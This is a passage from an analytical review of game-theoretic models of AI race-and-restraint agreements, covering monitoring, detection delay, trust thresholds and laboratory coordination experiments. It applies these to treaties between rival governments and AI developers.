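The date when cooperation stops being supportable depends heavily on assumptions about money and time. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until at least month 31.8, after which the scheduled restart comes too soon for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never supportable. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Computing power that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect. If the agreement also commits both sides to the same safety research, joint restraint becomes less dangerous and worth more, and the date moves to month 25.5.

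Countries with more equal computing power have less time to respond to each other. At the start of the pause, a follower that is still six months behind but matches the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, no agreement between the two is possible. Parity may make it easier to agree on fair terms, but the shorter response time works against a deal.

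Gan presents month 18.9 as the result of an example, and the values it assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence. The example also assumes that a follower gains something decisive by passing the leader's frozen position. In Gan's simulation, a follower that raced from the first day of a 36-month pause without any response would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced systems first, in month 39.6. So the response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it to attack.

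A more dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to sustain. In the game, an open race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, while Gan's simulation of a full-speed race gives 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear detection. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. Katzke and Futerman expect the danger of racing to make states want restraint. In Gan's model it does, but it also makes them reluctant to respond to a violation.

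### Deterring violations and making restraint safe

Gan's claim that cooperation is supportable means only that joint restraint is an equilibrium. "Mutual racing remains an equilibrium too", Gan writes. A country that restrains while its rival races gets 1.0 if inspectors catch the rival in time and 0.6 if they don't, so it expects 0.6 + 0.4*q*, which is less than 1.0 unless detection is certain. A country that expects its rival to race should therefore race too, however much it has already paid for inspectors. Monitoring, like the sanctions in the first section, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt but doesn't remove the worse equilibrium.

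Gan does not calculate how much doubt the agreement could survive, but we can apply the required-confidence formula from the previous section to Gan's payoffs. The calculations from here on are this reference's own.

If detection is equally likely whichever country races, a country loses 0.4(1 − *q*) by restraining against a racer and gains 2.2*q* − 0.7 by restraining with a partner. The required confidence is therefore

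*p*\* = 0.4(1 − *q*) / (1.8*q* − 0.3),

provided that *q* is at least 0.32. The cost of monitoring drops out, because each country has already paid it.

| Chance of timely detection (*q*) | Racing alone pays | Restraining alone pays | Required confidence (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 0.60 | Restraint never worthwhile |
| 32% | 2.50 | 0.73 | About 100% |
| 35% | 2.43 | 0.74 | 79% |
| 42% | 2.28 | 0.77 | About 50% |
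| 50% | 2.10 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.55 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.96 | 3% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Verification therefore has two thresholds. When the chance of detection reaches about 32%, a country that is certain its rival will comply is deterred from cheating, and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. Joint restraint becomes risk-dominant only at about 42%. Between those thresholds, both governments could still sensibly race if they doubted each other's compliance. With a 35% chance of detection, for example, a government that was 75% sure its rival would comply should race.

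A gap like this exists in any model in which monitoring gradually reduces the payoff from racing alone. When monitoring is just strong enough to remove the advantage of cheating, a country whose partner complies does equally well by complying or racing, but it still loses something by complying if the partner races. It should therefore comply only if it is certain that its partner will.

In *Part III*, a report on tamper-resistant hardware that could prove how an AI chip's owner uses it, Aarne and Petrie (2025) assign a payoff of 1 to joint restraint, 1.5 to winning a race and 0 to losing it, and assume a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Faster detection lowers the chance that the first country to cheat wins the race. They find that an agreement can be stable if that chance is below 74%. With the same payoffs, joint restraint is risk-dominant only if the chance is below about 62%.

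### What the extra safety costs

In Gan's model, both countries prefer the lowest monitoring intensity that deters violations, since they would rather not pay for more. That intensity is exactly at the first threshold, where restraint requires complete confidence, so the agreement is more vulnerable to doubt than one with more monitoring.

With a response window of 12 months for both countries, the minimum monitoring costs each of them 0.86 and leaves each with 1.64 if both restrain. Reaching the second threshold costs each 1.24 and leaves each with 1.26. This is still better than the 1.0 from an open race, but the extra monitoring that makes the agreement safer uses up more than half of the agreement's net gain. A finance ministry might well object to paying for inspections that appear to add nothing to deterrence.

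Even if the two sides spend the whole 1.5 on monitoring, the chance of timely detection is only 49% at the start of the pause, and each side needs to be 36% sure that the other will show restraint. If monitoring cost half as much, the same budget would raise the chance of detection to 74% and lower the required confidence to about 10%. Cheaper inspections would therefore make the agreement much less dependent on trust, as well as making it last longer.

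The position worsens as the follower's response window shrinks. The next table assumes the most monitoring that both countries would pay for and, like Gan, fixes the leader's window at 12 months, so the chance of detecting a secret advance by the leader stays at 49%.

| Month of the pause | Follower's response window (months) | Chance of detecting the follower in time | Leader's required confidence | Follower's required confidence |
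|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 49% | 36% | 36% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 38% | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 33% | 42% | 92% |

The follower's required confidence rises faster because inspectors are less and less likely to catch its violations in time, so it has less to gain by complying. The leader is no more tempted to violate than before, but it has more to fear from a follower that now needs so much reassurance. By the product criterion for parties with different payoffs, joint restraint stops being risk-dominant near month 12, when the two required confidences add up to about 100%. For the next seven months or so, the agreement still passes Gan's test, but racing is the safer choice when the parties doubt each other.

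Month 12 is also a generous estimate. Monitoring at that level uses up the whole gain from cooperation, so neither government would have a positive reason to sign, and with less monitoring the date comes earlier. The date is also earlier between equal powers. In Gan's example, two countries have the same capability and computing power, and a breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. Cooperation between them is supportable until month 12.4, but joint restraint is risk-dominant only until about month 4.5.

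Expensive monitoring could make signing an agreement some evidence that a country means to restrain. Suppose each country has to pay 1.35 at the start of the pause for monitoring at a rate of 0.05 findings per month. A country planning to race could then expect at most 0.86 from signing, after paying for the monitoring, so it would do better to refuse and get 1.0. Signing the cheapest deterrent agreement provides no such evidence, because a country that planned to cheat could expect 1.64 from it. But governments also sign treaties to please allies or voters, so a rival might not find the signature very reassuring.

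### Fast detection and a full response

If detection is certain and fast enough for a full response, a country that restrains alone gets 1.0, the same as in an open race, so it risks nothing by trying restraint first. Even a 90% chance of timely detection reduces the expected loss from restraining alone from 0.4 to 0.04, and a government that was only 3% sure that its rival would restrain could reasonably do so itself. Katzke and Futerman's claim that trust matters little would then be right, although for a different reason. Even an untrustworthy rival couldn't do much damage before the other side responded.

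The response matters as much as detection. Suppose inspectors catch every violation within the window, but restarting recovers only half of what the country lost by waiting and takes away only half of what the violator gained. Restraining alone is then worth 0.8 and racing alone 2.1, the same as with a 50% chance of detection and a complete response, so the required confidence is again 33%. A country that dismisses its researchers or lets its data centres deteriorate during a pause could lose much of the protection that its inspectors provide. In Gan's model, detecting a violation after the window closes has no value.

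## Detection delay and waiting for the other side to stop first

Gan's inspectors look for a country that is secretly racing. News that a rival has stopped also matters, because a firm that would gladly stop alongside its rival may keep racing until it hears that the rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how the speed of this news affects a race between two AI developers.

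In the model, two firms advance the same technology at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. A firm that has stopped still earns profits from what it has built, but those profits shrink while its rival keeps advancing. Until both have stopped, a disaster may end all profits for both at any time. The risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has got, so a firm that stops alone makes neither of them safer.

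### When each firm sees the other stop at once

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and continued development brings disaster at a rate λ, called the hazard. When α is larger than λ, a firm gains by continuing even if its rival has stopped. In the example that Fudenberg and Koh use for most of their results, α is 0.5, and the rival's progress lowers a firm's profits at a rate β of 0.25. They give no unit of time, but these are easiest to think of as yearly rates.

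Suppose the hazard starts low and rises as the technology advances. While it is below α − β, here 0.25, both firms do better by racing on than by stopping together. Between 0.25 and 0.5, both would do better by stopping together, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each gains by racing whatever the other does. Above 0.5, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each firm does better by stopping if the other stops and by racing if the other races.

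Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other stop immediately, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. They prove that no equilibrium then takes the technology past the point where the hazard reaches α. If one firm has already stopped when the technology reaches that point, the other gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too. If both are still racing, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. A firm that stops therefore gets the payoff from joint restraint. A firm that continues gets at most what it would earn by advancing alone while its rival stood still, which is worse past that point, so both stop.

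This holds in every equilibrium, whereas under the agreements in the previous section, joint racing remained an equilibrium unless detection was certain. Joint racing is no longer an equilibrium here because the firms have real-time visibility (each sees the other's choice while it can still change its own) and because a firm that stops can count on the other to follow. The argument also works for more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and follow, down to the last, which prefers to stop anyway.

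However, instant visibility does not resolve the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The firms still continue until the hazard reaches 0.5, although they would stop at 0.25 if they could bind each other.

### When news of a stop takes time

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is conclusive, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet. During the delay, the firm that stopped first loses profits to a rival that is pulling ahead, and the disaster can still happen.

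To study the delay by itself, Fudenberg and Koh hold the hazard constant at a level above α. The firms are then in a stag hunt from the start, and with instant visibility both would stop at once. With a delay, a firm has to compare racing forever with stopping first and hoping that its rival finds out in time. The two are equally good when the detection rate is

ω̄ = *r*α / (λ − α + β),

where *r* is the rate at which the firms discount future profits. Impatience raises the threshold, because the reward for stopping first comes later, and so does a larger gain from a firm's own progress. A higher hazard or a more damaging rival lowers it, because both make an endless race worse.

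In their example *r* is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. (These values violate Fudenberg and Koh's condition that *r* be larger than α − β, but the results used here do not need it.) If the rates are per year, stopping first is worthwhile as long as news of the stop takes less than 15 years on average to reach the rival. That seems very slow for a race in which disaster strikes after one year on average. At the threshold, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of hearing of the stop before the disaster.

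Such a small chance is enough because a firm that stops first risks 0.44 years of current profits for a chance to gain almost 9. In the same units, joint racing is worth 1.18 to each firm, stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74, and joint restraint is worth 10. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, joint racing is less disastrous, and the threshold rises to 1/7, or an average delay of seven years.

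If detection is slower than the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. This is a result about the worst case. Equilibria in which both firms stop exist at the same detection rate, and the model does not say which kind the firms will end up in. If detection is faster than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. (The exact threshold applies to this example and others with constant rates. For more general payoffs, Fudenberg and Koh prove that every equilibrium stops once detection is fast enough, but the speed that guarantees it may be higher.)

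Even if both firms eventually stop, they may stop too late. Each would rather stop second, because the second to stop ends up slightly ahead, so both may hold out for a while. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Faster detection shortens the wait because it leaves less time to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the expected time that the firms race beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay. With the example's values, this upper limit is about five months if detection takes a week on average, and about 15 days if it takes a day. Racing beyond the ceiling for five months would be a serious risk at this hazard, though the firms may well stop much sooner.

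### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if given proof that it would not be stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be facing a rival that will never stop. They call this rival "crazy", but its reasons make no difference to the model. It could be a firm that estimates the hazard at 0.4 and so, with α at 0.5, would keep developing even after its competitor had stopped.

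This doubt differs from strategic uncertainty. Fast detection can settle a fear that the other side will lose its nerve, but it can't make an unwilling rival stop. It also tempts each side to wait for the other to stop first.

Suppose two firms have agreed to stop today. Firm A can stop as agreed or keep racing until it has proof that Firm B has stopped. If B never stops, A does better by waiting, because it gets the 1.18 from joint racing instead of the 0.74 from stopping alone. If B has stopped, A's waiting prolongs the danger for both firms, and how much A loses depends on how long it takes to get proof that B has stopped. A loses 5.9 by waiting if the average delay is four years, but only 3.1 if it is one year.

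Suppose A thinks there is an 8.3% chance that B is the kind of firm that stops. With a four-year detection delay, A's expected loss from waiting is 0.083 × 5.9, or about 0.49, and its expected gain is 0.917 × 0.44, or about 0.40, so A stops as agreed. With a one-year delay, the expected loss falls to 0.26 and the expected gain is unchanged, so A waits for proof. B reasons the same way and also waits, so neither firm stops and neither gets the proof it is waiting for.

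Faster news has the opposite effect on a firm that is thinking of stopping first, without an agreed date. Such a firm bets that its rival will also stop after hearing the news, and the bet is better if the rival hears sooner. The next table converts the odds in Fudenberg and Koh's example into probabilities, showing how likely A must think B is to ever stop for each way of stopping to make sense for A.

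| Average detection delay | Confidence needed to stop together on an agreed date | Confidence needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |
| 1 week | 82% | 5% |

With a two-year delay, the two figures divide levels of trust into three zones. Below 9%, nobody stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. From 9% to 17%, firms that can stop do so immediately in one equilibrium, while in another nobody ever stops.

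When each firm puts the probability that its rival is rational above 17%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is, in every equilibrium, at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. Odds here are the probability that the rival is rational divided by the probability that it is not. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the actual odds are 1 and the threshold odds are 0.21, so two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most about 4%. This guarantee does not protect a rational firm whose rival is the kind that never stops.

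### Faster detection can first hurt and then help

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the conflict between the two effects with trust odds of 0.09, equivalent to the 8.3% used above. When the detection rate is below about 0.43, an average delay of more than 28 months, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Between 0.43 and about 1.79, waiting for proof is more attractive than stopping on time, and stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Above 1.79, a delay of less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In this example, two governments that cut the delay from three years to one would eliminate the only equilibrium in which they stop.

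From 1.79 on, agreeing on a date still doesn't work, and stopping depends on one firm going first and the other following when it hears. The guarantee is very weak just above this threshold, where the upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is close to 100%. The limit falls to 56% at a delay of three months, and only to 30% even when the news is instant. The probability is much lower than these limits in some equilibria, including one in which a designated leader stops at once, but the model gives no reason to expect the firms to settle on one of them.

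In the example, faster detection does this damage only if each firm puts the chance that the other would ever stop between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection moves the firms directly from the middle zone to the one with the guarantee. But the range depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.6, it runs from about 34% to 42%, and two rival governments could easily doubt each other that much. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real AI developers.

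The more robust lesson is that stopping on an agreed date requires less trust than going first when verification is slow, but much more when it is fast. A treaty with weekly inspections might therefore work better if one side halted part of its programme and the other followed after checking than if both halted on the same day. The parties would still have to settle who goes first, and each would prefer to go second.

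In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took the key conclusion to be that avoiding disaster depends on the ability to trust other firms. That is true when a rival might never stop. In the example, if a firm thinks there is less than about a 4.7% chance that its rival would ever stop, even instant detection can't prevent disaster. But when both firms are known to be rational, fast enough detection can prevent it.

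### Restarting, and disagreement about the danger

The results about delay and trust cover only two firms. With more firms, each might have to wait for proof from several rivals, and the danger could remain if even one of them did not stop.

The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, and that the danger ends when development stops. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the risk persist after both firms have stopped, for instance because the systems they have built remain dangerous. A firm then gains safety by stopping only if further progress would have increased the hazard. With a constant hazard, as in the worked example, neither firm would have a reason to stop, however quickly it learned what the other was doing.

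Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and of their assumptions this is the furthest from the agreements proposed for AI. It makes news of a stop completely convincing, since a firm that has stopped in March will still be stopped in June. It also makes stopping first more dangerous, because the firm can't resume if its rival doesn't follow. A government that could restart would find it easier to stop first but harder to persuade its rival that the stop would last. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem for later work. In Gan's model, by contrast, the threat to restart deters violations.

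*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that try to limit the pace of development rather than stop for good. In the model, a firm can use a new system internally for some time before its rival sees it. A longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning restraint more attractive.

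## How often pairs and groups make the safe choice in experiments

The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model calculate their best response exactly. Real people may be bolder or more cautious. Economists have tested this since the late 1980s by paying students to play stag hunts in the lab. In the experiments below, players can't talk or watch each other choose, and they learn the result only after the round. Cooperating in these games corresponds to restraint, and the safe choice corresponds to racing.

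### Pairs with changing partners

In "Communication in Coordination Games" (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross had students choose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 points if their partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option was worth choosing only if a student was at least 80% sure that the partner would choose it too. In the version without messages, 30 students played 22 rounds with changing partners. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim report in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020) that these students overwhelmingly chose the safe option.

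The same four economists had already found that players do not always reach the better equilibrium. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1990), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues added a third option to the stag hunt which, like cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, was never a player's best choice. In their survey of this literature, *When and Why* (2007), Devetag and Ortmann note that players rarely chose the third option. Yet changing its payoffs could change which equilibrium they reached. In a 1987 version of the paper, Ross, Cooper and colleagues suggested that players initially allow for some chance that their partner will choose it. A government might likewise be influenced by the possibility of a move that no sensible rival would make.

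In "Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games" (2001), Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck had 192 students each play one of three games for 75 rounds, randomly paired within groups of eight. All three games have a required confidence of 80%, but a wrong choice reduces a player's payoff much more in some than in others.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
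| Both cooperate | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Cooperating alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Playing safe while the partner cooperates | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Both play safe | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Expected loss from cooperating if the partner's choice is a coin toss | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Share cooperating in round 8 | 31% | 55% | 71% |

The 71% includes 64 students from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. The required-confidence formula does not explain these differences. Students may have cooperated more in Game 3 because a mistake lost them fewer points. But joint cooperation also earned 33 points more than joint safety in that game, compared with only 5 more in Game 1, so the larger gain may have attracted them instead.

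Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight such experiments, including those from 1992 and 2001, with 970 subjects in total. They compared the first round with the eighth, which was the last round that every experiment reached. The ranges in the next table cover games with different payoffs but the same or nearly the same required confidence.

| Required confidence | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 8 |
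|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90–91% | 96–100% |
| 50% | 69% | 90% |
| 67–69% | 73–90% | 53–90% |
| 75% | 47–60% | 0–56% |
| 80% | 41–75% | 13–71% |
| 87.5% | 52% | 0% |

People start out fairly willing to cooperate, even when cooperating is the worse choice according to the formula. In the hardest game, about half of them cooperated in the first round and nobody did by the eighth. Governments negotiating over AI may get only one or two rounds, so the first-round results in the first column are perhaps the better guide to their behavior. Those results are still not very reassuring, because if half of all players cooperate, both players cooperate in only about a quarter of randomly formed pairs.

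Risk dominance predicts the average outcome quite well but leaves much unexplained. Most players cooperated in both games where cooperating was risk-dominant, but also in several where it wasn't. In round 1, players were about 19 percentage points more likely to cooperate when cooperating was risk-dominant, even after Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for the required confidence. By round 8, risk dominance made no clear difference of its own, but lowering the required confidence by 10 percentage points raised cooperation by about 18 points. Groups with identical payoffs could still end up with very different levels of cooperation. In one game with a required confidence of 75%, everyone was cooperating by round 8 in at least one session and nobody was in at least one other. Among the games with a required confidence of 80%, part of the variation seems to come from how often the same two people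 could expect to meet again.

### Sixteen games at once

The older experiments covered a narrow range of payoffs, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts on one screen with a partner they would never meet again. Players always earned 90 points if both cooperated and 60 if both made the safe choice. The games differed in how much a player gained by matching a partner's cooperation and how much a player lost by cooperating alone. Each cell below shows the share of students who cooperated in the final round, with the required confidence in brackets.

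| Gain from matching cooperation | Loss of 20 from cooperating alone | Loss of 30 | Loss of 40 | Loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |
| 25 | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| 45 | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| 65 | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |

Cooperation was nearly universal at the bottom left and rare in most of the games with a required confidence above 50%. The exception is the game at the top left, where half the students cooperated even though the required confidence was 80%. Only 10% cooperated in the game where it was 67%. A student who cooperated alone lost 20 points in the first game and 50 in the second. The prize for joint cooperation was the same in both, so it can't explain the result, though it might have in the 2001 experiment. Students apparently worried about the size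 of the loss as well as the odds. If governments do too, reducing what a party loses by restraining alone would help an agreement more than the formula implies.

To test whether the students chose the safe option simply because they disliked risk, the experimenters paid another 70 students in chances of winning a fixed prize. A player who wants the prize should then maximise the chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. These students behaved almost exactly like the others, so players were probably held back by doubt about their partners rather than by a general aversion to risk.

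Other students, who played just one of the 16 games throughout, cooperated much more than those who played all 16. This was true even of the game with a required confidence of 62%, where only 20% of those playing all 16 ended up cooperating. Dal Bó and colleagues found signs that caution spread between games, since students at first cooperated less in a game when its neighbours on the screen were harder. Rival governments also deal with each other on many matters at once, and a quarrel over trade or territory might make them more cautious about cooperating on AI.

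### Groups that depend on their weakest member

A lone defector can ruin the result for everyone in a weakest-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, where each player's earnings depend on the lowest contribution in the group. The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Between 14 and 16 students each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and earned, in dollars,

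0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (the student's own number).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when another chose 1 earned only $0.10. The game has seven equilibria, one for each number the whole group might choose, and everybody prefers the one at 7.

The groups played ten rounds and quickly fell to the worst equilibrium. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) reports that more than three-quarters of the students were choosing 1 by the end. In some sessions, the experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number, and almost everyone switched to 7. When they restored the cost, the group fell back to the worst equilibrium. Several other teams have reproduced the collapse with the same payoffs and groups of 6 to 14.

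Pairs who stayed together did much better. Devetag and Ortmann report that two students who played the same game repeatedly with each other reached 7, while students who met a new partner each time did not. The prospect of meeting again can help from the first round. In a stag hunt that Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton ran in 2001, 60% of students with a permanent partner cooperated in round one, compared with 30% of those whose partners changed. A student with a permanent partner can accept losing a round or two to show that he means to cooperate. The United States and China are a permanent pair in this sense, though losing a round might do them far more harm.

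Why does the number of players matter so much? In van Huyck and colleagues' game, raising one's number by one step costs 10 cents. It earns 20 cents if everyone else is already at the higher step or above, and nothing if anyone is below it. The step is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others are high enough is at least 50%. With a single partner, the partner must be 50% likely to cooperate. With *n* players who choose independently, each of the others must cooperate with a probability of at least

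0.5<sup>1/(*n* − 1)</sup>.

If players choose independently, a player in a group of six must think each of the others is 87% likely to cooperate for there to be an even chance that they all do. In a group of fifteen, the figure is 95%. A player in the larger group who thinks each of the others is 90% likely to cooperate would put the chance that all fourteen do at only 23%.

Assuming that the parties choose independently may overstate the problem. If the same news makes all of them bolder or more nervous, their choices will tend to agree, and the trust needed in each member of a group of fifteen lies somewhere between 50% and 95%. Shared news could also make them all defect.

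People can cooperate less in larger groups even without experience of the game. In *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*, Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024) analyse a stag hunt that 718 Austrian pupils aged 9 to 18 played once in a pair and once in a group of five. Cooperation in the group paid only if all five cooperated. Overall, 31% cooperated in pairs and 11% in groups.

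The pupils played with one of three sets of payoffs. In pairs, 18% cooperated when the required confidence was 87.5%, 25% when it was 75%, and 52% when it was 58%. In groups of five, only 14% cooperated in the last of these games, which requires each of the other four to be 87% likely to cooperate. If pupils chose independently at these rates, about 27% of pairs would succeed at that game, but only about one in 20,000 groups of five.

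### Rules that tolerate some defectors

The arithmetic changes a lot if cooperation can succeed despite a few defections. Suppose again that a player needs a 50% chance of success and that the others choose independently.

| Defectors among the others that cooperation can survive | Trust needed in each other member of a group of six | Trust needed in each other member of a group of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
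| 0 | 87% | 95% |
| 1 | 69% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 81% |
| 3 | 31% | 74% |

A group of fifteen that can survive three defectors needs less trust in each member than a group of six that can't survive any. For AI, the number of defectors an agreement can survive depends partly on technology. A treaty could stay in force after three of its fifteen parties left, but it wouldn't protect the rest if one of those three could build a superintelligence alone.

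Experiments suggest that people respond to the rule that sets their earnings even more than to the number of players. Devetag and Ortmann describe a 2001 study by van Huyck, Battalio and Frederick Rankin, in which groups of five or seven earned money according to either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest contribution. The choice of rule affected first-round play more than adding two members did.

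*Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2008) reports experiments in which groups of five people chose numbers from 1 to 7 for 20 rounds. As in the classic experiment, everyone earned most if all chose 7. In a weakest-link game, anyone who chose a number above the group's lowest earned nothing that round. In a median game, anyone who missed the group's median (its middle number) earned nothing. The average lowest number in the weakest-link game was 1.3, while the average median in the median game was 6.0. Part of that gap is due to the safe choice in the weakest-link game, where choosing 1 guaranteed a decent payoff, whereas in the median game 1 was as risky as any other number.

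A rule based on the median can also leave a group stuck between the lowest and highest choices. In an earlier experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, groups of nine played a median game for ten rounds. According to Goeree and Holt, the median stayed at its first-round level in all twelve sessions.

### The cost of cooperating

Goeree and Holt tested how far the cost of effort alone could determine the outcome. Pairs of students at the University of Virginia each chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each student earned the lower of the two efforts in cents, minus either 25% or 75% of their own effort. At either cost, any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it, and both earn the most when they choose 170. An extra unit of effort costs 0.25 or 0.75 cents and earns 1 cent only if the partner's effort is higher, so a player expects to gain from it only if the chance of that is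 above 25% at the low cost or 75% at the high cost.

Students' efforts started near the middle of the range in both versions, and then the two versions drifted apart. In the last three of ten rounds, the average effort was 159 when effort was cheap and 126 when it was expensive. Two extra sessions lasted 20 rounds, and efforts stopped moving towards the extremes after the sixth or seventh round. Some sessions settled well short of the best equilibrium, and some with expensive effort stayed well above the worst, so the outcomes were less clear-cut than theory would suggest.

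For larger groups, Goeree and Holt use a rule that extends risk dominance. It favours high effort if the cost of one more unit of effort, summed over all *n* players, is less than what a single player gains when the group's minimum effort rises by one unit. Each player's cost must therefore be below 1/*n* of that gain. Morris and Shin's rule gives the same threshold, because a player who thinks every number of cooperators among the others is equally likely puts the chance that all of them cooperate at 1/*n*.

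The cost limit is 50% for a pair, 33% for a group of three, and about 7% for a group of fifteen. So the 50% cost in van Huyck and colleagues' game was far above the limit for a group of that size. When effort was free, 96% of their students chose the highest number. Goeree and Holt also tested groups of three. At a cost of 10%, efforts rose until everyone reached the top and stayed there, while at 50% efforts fell. Each version had only one session of twelve students, but efforts moved in the same direction as they did for pairs.

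If a restraint agreement had fifteen members and benefited them only when all of them complied, the burden of complying would have to be very small relative to the benefit before complying became the safer choice. With only two members, the burden could be much larger. Reducing it, for instance by letting companies sell the AI systems they already have, might therefore matter most in agreements with many members and a strict rule about how many must comply.

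### Teams instead of individuals

Most big decisions by states and companies pass through several people. In *Efficiency gains from team-based coordination*, Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) found in experiments with 1,101 participants that teams of three coordinate much better than people who decide alone. The details here are from the 2008 version, which had 825 participants.

Each group had five individuals or five teams. Members of a team could chat with each other but not with other teams, and had to agree on one number. Each member received the full payoff, so a team had the same incentives as an individual.

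| Weakest-link game over 20 rounds | Five individuals | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice in round 1 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Average lowest number in the group | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Rounds in which all five made the same choice | 41% | 69% |
| Average earnings per person per round (maximum 130) | 93 | 115 |

The payoffs were the same as in the 1990 experiment, but counted in points instead of cents. Teams had an advantage from the first round, before they could have learned from play. Feri and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices. In the model, teams gave more weight than individuals to what they could have earned by choosing other numbers. Teams were also slower to give up on a good outcome after a disappointing round.

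In the harsher version, where choosing above the lowest number earned nothing, teams again earned more than individuals, 85 points against 53. Individuals would have earned at least 70 by always choosing 1, so trying to cooperate left them worse off. The lowest number averaged 3.4 for teams and 1.3 for individuals, but with only six groups of each kind, that gap could be due to chance.

This is somewhat encouraging for agreements between states, but the three members of a team shared every gain equally, and the officials, generals and executives who shape AI policy do not. A team's voting rule also matters. Feri and colleagues cite two studies by Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson, in which two people jointly filled the role of one player in a stag hunt. Pairs cooperated more successfully than individuals when one member's vote was enough to commit the pair to cooperation, but less successfully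 when both had to vote for it. A government that needs a legislature's consent before it can restrain its companies is closer to the pairs that needed both votes. A government that needs several agencies to agree before it can leave an agreement is instead biased toward cooperation.

### Is failure the exception?

Devetag and Ortmann reviewed experiments run since the early 1990s and concluded that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. Many researchers had concluded that it was common because coordination collapsed in the earlier experiments.

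Devetag and Ortmann argue that the famous experiments happened to combine many obstacles, and that removing almost any of them helps. Players cooperate more when the safe option is less attractive, when the group is smaller or when partners stay together. They also cooperate more when they can raise their contributions in small steps, or when the same total earnings are spread over more rounds, because each attempt to cooperate then costs less. Talking beforehand and seeing what others have done usually help too. Devetag and Ortmann think most of these changes make an experiment more realistic, since people outside the laboratory talk, meet repeatedly and adjust gradually.

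In a study that Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio published in 2000, groups of eight students played 75 stag hunts with randomly changing partners. The value of the safe option and the labels of the options changed every round, so nobody could just repeat the last move. In the rounds where the safe option was risk-dominant, the share of cooperative choices rose from 65% at the beginning to about 90% by the end. The students could not talk or watch each other choose. But they knew they would keep meeting the same seven people, and in about half the rounds cooperating was itself the risk-dominant choice.

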